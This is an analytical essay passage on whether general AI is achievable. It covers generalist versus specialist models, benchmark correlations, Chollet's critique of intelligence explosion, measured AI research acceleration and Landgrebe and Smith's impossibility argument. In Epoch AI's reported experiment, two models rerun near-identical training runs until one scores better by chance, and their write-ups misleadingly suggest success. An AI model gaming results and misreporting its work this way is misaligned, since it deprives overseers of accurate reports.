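This goal is very broad. A system that reached it could become better than any doctor, plumber or mathematician. It would need a way of learning that worked for all these jobs, though it would not have to be good at all of them from the start. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, writing that specialising in a wide range of tasks "requires the ability to learn generic knowledge". They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts from others. The 100 shared units stand for that generic knowledge.

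The measure that Goldfeder and colleagues propose also depends on how much each skill counts, since one agent might learn Spanish faster and another plumbing. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. They fault the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but testing whether a system can adapt to any human task would require at least as many.

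### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI compared three of its systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). In competitive programming, contestants write programs that solve puzzles within limits on time and memory. The first system, o1, is a general language model that learned to reason at length before answering, through training that rewarded successful attempts. OpenAI built the second, o1-ioi, for one contest, the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). It gave o1 more training on programming and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing answers. The third, o3, is a later general model without that procedure.

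For each part of each problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs, along with inputs to test them on. Programs that gave the same outputs on all the test inputs went into one group. OpenAI's software ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest parts.

On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, o1 reached a rating of 1673, in the 89th percentile of competitors. The extra training raised this to 1807, discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214. The specialist therefore scored 541 points higher than the general model it came from, and three quarters of that improvement came from choosing among answers. But o3 later reached 2724, in the 99.8th percentile.

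At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems and the same limit on submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 made about a thousand attempts at each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had also developed its own way of checking answers. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the results.

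The contest was unequal because o3 was trained with far more computing power and some newer data. A version of o3 tuned for the olympiad might well have beaten o3, just as o1-ioi beat o1. The results are better evidence that a specialist's lead can be short-lived than that specialising is useless. Hand-designed procedures can still help a weaker general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of grouping, ranking and submitting programs to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, up to a gold medal score on the 2025 problems.

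Olympiad mathematics has a similar history. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two dedicated systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 on the new problems, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and an experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Gemini had some special preparation, including a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and tips on this kind of contest, so it was not a pure generalist, though it was much closer to one than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were.

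### Proteins

The results are more mixed for proteins, the example Goldfeder and colleagues chose. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. Onava, a partner company, then made and tested some of the designs.

In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences, the chains of chemical units that fold into those shapes, and helped choose which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built for designing proteins, reported 19%. The experiments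 were separate, so the two rates are only roughly comparable, and GPT-6.2's rate partly reflects the specialised models' help. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successful designs were for a single target, and another target had only one.

Success rates were higher in a second test. OpenAI's models wrote 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 (70%) bound. They also redesigned 272 fragments of antibodies used as medicines, and 179 (66%) could still bind. These rates are not comparable with the 10.9%, because changing part of a working antibody is probably easier than designing a binder from scratch.

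OpenAI also ran comparisons on computers, where its models often came out ahead of dedicated ones.

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Dedicated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a chosen overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

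The 43.7% came from an unreleased research model, and 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion at designing three-dimensional shapes. Some of the scores may reflect memory, since a model trained on much of the public scientific record could have seen the answers. RFdiffusion also has successors, including the one in *RFD4-Proteina*, from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA, so a model that beats RFdiffusion may not beat the best specialist.

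oaoage reports that OpenAI's general models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. That is AlphaFold's task, so Goldfeder and colleagues' example still holds. But the table makes it hard to generalize from the example, even within the study of proteins.

Specialised language models still beat general ones on some tests. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, it beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a test of skills such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. It also had the highest score of any available model on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. These were OpenAI's internal tests, and six out of eleven is a narrow win for a specialist in its own field. OpenAI describes a later version as combining the coding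 and tool use of its general model GPT-5.5 with greater skill in drug discovery.

A specialist like this depends on the generalist. In the invented example, its developers start from a system that has already done the 100 units of shared learning and add a few units for their own field. If this is the most efficient way to make good specialists, progress in specialised systems will usually come with progress in general ones.

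### Do models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others?

If learning carries over between tasks, a model that does well on one benchmark, or standard test, should tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This gap is smaller than one might expect if skill at mathematics had little to do with skill at coding.

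Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

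Other analyses found an even stronger common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. The usual figure for human test scores is 40% to 60%. But these percentages depend heavily on which models and tests a researcher includes, and the number of factors can change too. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors in language models with another that found one.

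Scores on two skills can also correlate strongly when training in one doesn't improve the other. Suppose a company improves its model's coding and legal knowledge every year through separate work, and three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 on coding and 10, 40 and 70 on law. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark.

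Krakauer reduced this problem by comparing models from the same period on four benchmarks. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation. Among four released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length had arrived, it accounted for 64%. Models may have been becoming more specialised, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to tell.

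Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at many things together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work.

The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. It distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to how much developers spend on training data for particular industries, since they would hardly need such data if a single ability determined performance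 on every task. This evidence is also inconclusive, because training on such data might still improve other skills.

The deep and contingent worlds correspond to the two versions of the cost example, with a lot of shared learning in the first and almost none in the second. Even with no shared learning, one generalist costs no more than a set of specialists unless the tasks interfere with each other, so neither world makes broad systems impossible. Epoch AI doubts there is any limit in principle on covering more tasks by training on them, but in a contingent world every gain "must be paid for". A model in that world might also do badly at jobs its developers hadn't thought of, which matters more in unfamiliar environments than on a published benchmark.

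### An uneven generalist

A strong common factor is compatible with large gaps in ability, such as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Correlations don't show a gap that every model shares, just as they didn't show that the chess programs couldn't understand French. Krakauer's data also include two benchmarks, one for writing code and one for difficult general knowledge, whose correlation is only 0.04.

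A system with a few such gaps could still be an AGI by OpenAI's definition, but not by Hassabis's. Both definitions, though, compare the system with people. A system could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and still be far better than any unaided human.

### Internal experts and outside tools

Goldfeder and colleagues allow an important exception to their argument. They say a system that folds both proteins and laundry might match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization". Some large language models divide their work internally in this way. For each small piece of text, a part of the network called a router selects a few of many sub-networks, known as experts, and leaves the rest idle. Goldfeder and colleagues treat the use of this design as an admission that uniform networks have limits.

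That may be right, but the router and the experts learn together, share other parts of the network and are used as one model. If such a model can count as a single system, the case for specialisation is a case for building a generalist from specialised parts. By the same standard, a brain can be a single system even if it has many specialised parts.

It is less obvious how to count outside tools. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Depending on the set-up, between 22% and 35% of the designs bound, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) puts the total at 354 of 1,320 designs and stresses that Claude was operating existing protein-design models, not replacing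 them.

Vonk writes that Claude decided which of these models to install and run. But Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Anthropic gave it about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions on which tools to use, when to use them and how to filter the results. The run for many targets also took 12,500 hours of processing on high-end AI chips. Claude's success therefore owed a good deal to the people who built the tools and wrote the instructions. Horsman sees the advance as the ability to coordinate these tools through ordinary language, which lets people without expertise in protein design use them.

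Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to design the coordination between specialists. In Anthropic's experiment, a general model did much of the coordinating. That makes sense, because a coordinator has to understand many kinds of work well enough to assign them and notice when a result looks wrong.

If general intelligence is defined by paid work, it seems reasonable to count the model and its tools together, since human protein designers use the same software and their employers care about the proteins. If it is defined by cognitive abilities, skill borrowed from tools should count for less. The test is then whether the system can supply a missing skill, as it is for a society of specialists. o3's checking programs are a small example of a model making a tool it needed. Claude's proteins are not an example of this, because people had already built the models that designed them.

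## Does the environment set the limit on what intelligence can achieve?

Claude's protein designs depended on software, instructions and laboratories that people had already set up. Chollet argued in 2017 that all intelligence depends on its surroundings in this way, and that people's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their brains do. If so, a machine with a much better brain might accomplish little more than a clever person does.

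Chollet's essay was a response to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good first described in 1965. MIRI calls the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in its reply, but another copy is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a milder title that suits his arguments better.

### Chollet's case

Chollet saw a mind as one part of a system that also includes a body, other people, a culture and tools. He objected to treating intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without regard to its situation. Improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase output if the other machines can't keep up.

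He offered several kinds of evidence, which MIRI quotes. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and they can't acquire language when they return to other people. People with extraordinary IQs mostly lead ordinary lives. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. He thought science advances at a steady pace even though researchers train longer and work in narrower fields, and that physics had made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years.

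People could use these observations to support three quite different claims:

- Intelligence needs an environment in order to develop.
- The environment slows down what intelligence achieves, for example because experiments take time.
- The environment fixes a ceiling near the human level, which no brain could pass however long it worked.

Only the ceiling would make anything impossible, and even that would not rule out machines that match people.

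### A machine's upbringing

Yudkowsky accepted that children need other people but explained it by evolution. Genes can depend on anything that is always present. For example, the part of the brain that handles vision develops badly without light because nearly all our ancestors grew up with light. If one child in ten had grown up in darkness, the brain would probably have evolved another way to prepare for sight. Our ancestors faced no such pressure, so the lack of such a solution in nature is no evidence that engineers couldn't find one.

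Even if every intelligence needs an upbringing, a machine can have one. Language models learn from the written record of human culture, which is much of what an isolated child lacks. A machine may also need a body, but engineers can build robots. Chollet's first kind of evidence therefore concerns what AGI would require, and is little help in judging whether anyone can supply it.

Yudkowsky pointed out that proving that learning takes some experience doesn't prove that it takes a lot. His example was the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned in three days to play far better than any human, using only games against itself. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake people at reasoning or science in a similar way.

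Go is an unusually easy case, though, because a computer can play millions of games in a few days and the rules determine who won each one. There is no comparable way to find out whether a new drug works or whether a business plan is any good. AlphaGo Zero shows that human culture isn't always necessary, but feedback may not be as easy to get in other tasks.

### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

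Chollet's main evidence for a ceiling was that brilliant people don't take over the world. He argued that if the brain mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional control over their circumstances. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who replied on the blog *Windows on Theory*, partly agreed. He wrote that some individuals have changed history, but rarely through intelligence alone, and cited William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult.

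The computer scientist Scott Aaronson cited von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples to Chollet's argument. Yudkowsky objected more generally that people differ too little for comparisons between them to show much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and it could not have contained complicated new machinery. If an ability needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution would have had little chance to favor the combination.

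This objection is convincing. Someone who compared only cars with engines between 1.4 and 1.6 litres would find that the driver and tyres affected lap times more than the engine did, but would be wrong to infer that a racing engine makes no difference.

Yudkowsky also asked why Chollet's argument would not apply to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee achieves little more than other chimpanzees do, and it too is part of a larger system, yet humans have gone to the Moon. Our ancestors' surroundings contained no rockets, libraries or laboratories, so people must have been able to change the environment that limited them, and any limit that depends on the available tools will change when someone makes better ones.

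Chollet agreed that tools improve, but he credited civilisation rather than individuals. He wrote that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that this AI would be no more able to design something better than itself than any one person is. Yudkowsky replied that one mind can sometimes beat a large group. In Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of people who chose their moves together on an online forum, led by four strong players. People share their thoughts slowly through speech and writing, so a thousand brains are much less effective than one brain a thousand times as powerful might be. Chess suits Yudkowsky's argument because it requires only thought, whereas designing a better AI also requires chips, electricity and time to run experiments.

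Chollet's essay does not argue that AGI is impossible, since he expected superhuman AI in 2017. His later work is more directly about how to build AGI. In 2019 he proposed a measure of general intelligence, and in 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to create AGI.

Steady progress in science wouldn't establish a ceiling either, because linear growth has no upper limit. Whether progress has been steady is hard to settle because there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Barak thinks it has accelerated because scientists use their discoveries to make more discoveries, as when quantum physics led to better computers, which then helped physicists by running simulations. Yudkowsky largely accepted Chollet's description of recent decades but blamed badly run institutions. He also disputed Chollet's claim that bottlenecks always prevent exponential progress in practice, citing the exponential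 growth of the world economy.

### How much waiting slows a project

The claim that the environment slows intelligence down is much more plausible. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 60 thinking and 40 waiting for experiments. If they think s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/s)

times faster. With s = 10, it takes 6 days of thinking and 40 of waiting, so it is about 2.2 times faster. Even if thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 40 days, so it can be at most 2.5 times faster.

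That limit depends on the experiments staying the same. A better thinker might see that half of them are unnecessary, which would reduce the wait to 20 days and raise the limit to five. Running several experiments at once would raise it further. The limit also applies only to how soon the result arrives, not to how good it is.

Real research doesn't divide so neatly into thinking and waiting. Researchers with plenty of time can plan their experiments more carefully, and researchers with plenty of computers can afford to test poor ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that allows for such trade-offs. In this model, progress in AI software is proportional to

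(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. The table compares the two calculations, with computing power held constant in the second.

| Thinking or labour speeds up by | Project with 40% waiting | Greenblatt's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.4 times faster | 1.5 times faster |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 | 45 |

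The two models agree closely for small improvements but not for large ones, because waiting imposes a strict maximum in the first, while more labour always helps in the second, though by less and less. Nobody has observed a thousandfold increase, so both figures in the bottom row are guesses. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, their field might advance 50 times faster, which is close to what Greenblatt's model gives.

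### What has happened in AI research

AI companies now use their own systems to develop new ones, so their experience is some evidence of how much the environment hinders progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is an unusually detailed outside study of one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

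METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

The figure of 1.9 depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The index also has no natural unit, so scores rising twice as fast doesn't mean that Anthropic is making twice as many discoveries, or that its models are becoming useful in ordinary work twice as fast.

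METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against Chollet's prediction that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts will inevitably hold it back. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

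AI progress could double even while a large bottleneck holds it back. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) guesses that researchers would have to work about ten times faster to produce that doubling. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each contributes half and only the methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is higher because easy discoveries also run out sooner.

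On this estimate, each researcher does ten days of work in a day, but models improve only twice as fast, so most of the gain is lost to limits in the environment. The tenfold figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, but it comes from Cotra's assumptions, not from measurement, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Cotra does not think this loss makes rapid progress unlikely. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

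Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. After accounting for that extra computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, whereas doubling progress with labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. So a company can relieve the bottleneck by paying for more experiments, at least while it has the money and can get the chips.

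### When the machine is the bottleneck

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models for users.

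Suppose these tasks were a researcher's whole job, all of them were equally long, and agents did 46% of them instantly. The researcher would still have to do the other 54%, so the job could go at most 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. The arithmetic is the same as for waiting, but here the delay comes from what the agents can't yet do, so better agents would reduce it even if the environment stayed the same. A comment on a post by Thomas Kwa makes a similar calculation for programming. If half the work is something other than writing code, and code can't substitute for it, faster coding can at most double the output.

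Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out an entire research project by asking two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison, the researchers used a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processing on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

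On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. At equal running times, the part that counted achieved only 15%. Sol also appears to have copied it from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups misleadingly suggested success.

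The chips were part of the models' environment, and more of them might have helped, as might access to the internet, which human researchers can use. But Fable 5 still couldn't match the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the SDPO paper. Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training didn't fully solve the task either. The models had the idea and the computing power to test it, so in this experiment they were limited more by their skill in carrying it out than by their environment.

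This is compatible with METR's findings. A system can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, and METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Epoch AI's experiment shows that plenty of computing power isn't enough, but it covers a single invention, so it can't show how often models would succeed with others.

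### Slower feedback outside the laboratory

AI research may be one of the easiest fields to speed up, because its experiments run on computers. But in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades, not a few years, to transform the economy. After researchers invent a method, developers have to turn it into reliable products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

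Much of the delay comes from waiting for feedback from real use. A self-driving car has to cope with rare events that its developers may discover only after many miles on the road. Because mistakes can kill people, a company can't put a million unproven cars on the road to learn faster. It has to start with a few and add more as the cars prove safe. Better simulations can help, but developers have to check them against real roads.

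Like Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor think people owe most of their power to technology rather than biology. Their argument about feedback, however, concerns speed. It is strongest where mistakes are dangerous or results take years to appear, and weaker in programming or mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer within minutes. If a twelve-year drug project includes a five-year trial, faster thinking can make the project at most 2.4 times faster, unless scientists find an earlier sign of whether the drug works. Human scientists have to wait for the same trial, so the delay gives no reason to think a machine would do worse.

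## Can a program cope with an open-ended environment?

Delays affect people and machines alike. But Landgrebe and Smith argue that people can act sensibly in situations unlike any they have met before, and that no program ever will, however much time it is given.

### Minds as complex systems

Their book and their October 2026 paper together contain the following argument.

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
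2. Complex systems do not keep a stable statistical pattern.
3. So no model trained on samples of their behaviour can capture them, and no other kind of mathematical model can either.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. A machine as intelligent as people would have to run an adequate model of the human mind.
6. So no such machine is possible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. The parts of a complex system depend on one another, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts, and the range of states the system can be in changes over time. A clock, though complicated, is not complex in this sense, because its maker can write down rules that predict what it will do.

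Landgrebe and Smith express the second premise with the word "ergodic". A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases. They borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is equally likely to grow by half or shrink by 40%. Across all players, the average grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with $100, a few enormous winners bring the average after 100 rounds to about $13,150, while a typical player has 52 cents.

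A machine learning model's low error rate in tests guarantees good performance on future cases only if those cases come from the same source as the test cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always contain something that the training data did not.

A learner can easily cope with some non-ergodic processes. Suppose a drawer contains one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and each player draws a coin and keeps it. Across all players, half the flips are heads, but each player's own flips settle at either 90% or 10% heads. This process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, yet Laplace's rule of succession gets close to the coin's true chance of heads within a few dozen flips. They warn that simple examples like Peters's gamble don't carry over to real complex systems. That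 may be true, but then non-ergodicity alone can't establish their conclusion. Their argument also requires the future to differ from the past in ways that no learner could learn.

A program can also keep working after it loses the guarantee that it will. Last year's map of a city isn't guaranteed to match this year's streets, but most of it will still be right.

### Two replies from computing

Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical replies. One appeals to the universal approximation theorems, which describe what large neural networks can represent. They answer that the theorems assume a fixed function, but in a complex system the right response to a situation may keep changing, and the range of situations has no fixed boundary. They are right that the theorems don't show that a network could learn to behave like a person.

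The other reply starts from physics. David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, an idea now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate one, and the simulation would presumably be as intelligent as the original. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't answer that the mind is something more than physical. They make three other points:

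- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- The simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure.
- Even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce a single course of events and could not forecast an open environment.

The point about measurement is a good reason not to expect anyone to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. But it rules out only that route, and the engineers who built today's language models did not measure anyone's brain. The point about forecasting sets too high a standard, because people can't forecast an open environment either. A simulation that did whatever a particular person would have done would be exactly as intelligent as that person.

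### How good does a model have to be?

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* is William Rapaport's review of Landgrebe and Smith's book. Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. He objects mainly to the premise that AGI would need an adequate model of the human mind, because Landgrebe and Smith seem to use "adequate" to mean "perfect".

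Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. Two programs that sort the same list by different methods simulate each other, since they produce the same results. A program that also follows the same steps as another emulates it. Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI requires emulating the human "neurocognitive system". Rapaport replies that people differ greatly in ability, and that an AGI only has to perform within the human range, by any method.

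Landgrebe and Smith argue that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks. Self-driving cars, for example, would need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Human drivers have no such proof, and Rapaport suggests that a better standard is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some are of new kinds.

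The book's best reason for demanding exactness is that an approximate model of a complex system diverges from reality exponentially fast. This is a problem for anyone who makes a prediction and then stops looking. Suppose a driver's error about the car's position starts at one centimetre and doubles every second. After ten seconds with closed eyes, the error is more than ten metres. But if the driver looks every second and reduces the error to one centimetre each time, it never exceeds two. Frequent correction doesn't help with forecasting events far in the future, which people also do badly.

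Rapaport adds that a useful model has to leave things out, because an agent that attended to every detail of its surroundings would be too overwhelmed to act.

Rapaport also disputes the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to Turing's result about the halting problem, but Turing proved that a solution would lead to a contradiction, and they have no such proof. They rely on the failure of known methods and on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport points out that a textbook on complex systems, which they cite, describes such systems as "algorithmic".

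The book claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. That claim now looks doubtful. Rapaport wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though he thought it understood nothing it said.

### Do people meet the same standard?

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as responding adequately to new situations "without any preparation". But adults have had decades of preparation. Astronauts trained for years before they walked on the Moon, and newborn babies respond adequately to very little.

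People also learn from samples of the past. A child sees some conversations, dogs and staircases, and has to cope with others later, in a world that keeps changing. If past samples could never support competent action in such a world, people could not act competently in it either.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution gave the brain some ability that nobody knows how to reproduce. That is possible, but it would be a claim about the brain. The changing environment would no longer be evidence for it, since brains cope with the same environment.

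### New uses for a screwdriver

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) reach a similar conclusion from biology. They argue that general intelligence requires finding new affordances, meaning the opportunities and obstacles an environment presents to an agent with goals. A step, for example, affords climbing.

Roli and colleagues give the everyday example of a screwdriver, which is made to turn screws but can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance, because new ones appear as people's goals and surroundings change. They also argue that nobody can deduce one use from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight because it is heavy, but you couldn't deduce from this that one of its corners could crack a coconut.

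They argue that an algorithm starts with a fixed stock of objects, properties and relations and can only recombine them, like someone building with Lego bricks. The number of possible constructions is huge, but someone with sticky tape and a knife can do things that no list of bricks and connections covers. They conclude that algorithms cannot achieve AGI, but leave open the possibility that machines made from living cells could.

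They apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it might find that the block is hard and sharp. But it wouldn't know that these properties matter for opening the coconut and that being able to push the block to the left doesn't. If the task takes several such steps, and none of them brings the robot measurably closer to its goal, the robot can succeed only by luck.

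The argument is weakest where it infers that no algorithm can find the uses from the fact that nobody can list them. A program can write new English sentences even though nobody can list every sentence of English. Similarly, a program can work out from the block's weight, shape and hardness that it could serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts, without having to deduce the second use from the first. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could find the coconut-cracking use if it had the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They say that this would not count as a discovery, because the answer was implicit in the facts the program already had. By that standard, a person who knew the same three facts and used the block to crack a coconut would not have discovered anything either.

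A fixed set of parts can also allow plenty of novelty. A screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours can show 16^4096 different pictures, a number with 4,933 digits. Anyone could define that set of pictures in one sentence, and it includes pictures of every simple game anyone will ever design for such a screen.

It would be unfair to test a current language model on the engine block, because it has probably read the paper.

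Part of the argument is that programs have no goals of their own. Organisms build and repair themselves, so some things are good or bad for them, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. Roli and colleagues also say that an AI agent's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, not on its own history. The forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* contains the obvious reply that a language model has a history, in the settings it learned in training and in the record of its current task. The claim about goals is harder to test. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) develops it further, and the interview notes for Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) describe judging which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. This could be a serious obstacle if AGI has to choose its own purposes. But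 most employees work toward purposes set by their employer, and none of the definitions of AGI discussed so far requires a system to choose its own.

Roli and colleagues offer some evidence from simulations such as Avida, in which digital organisms compete and evolve but eventually stop becoming more complex. The simulations are tiny compared with life on Earth, however, which may be why the organisms stop.

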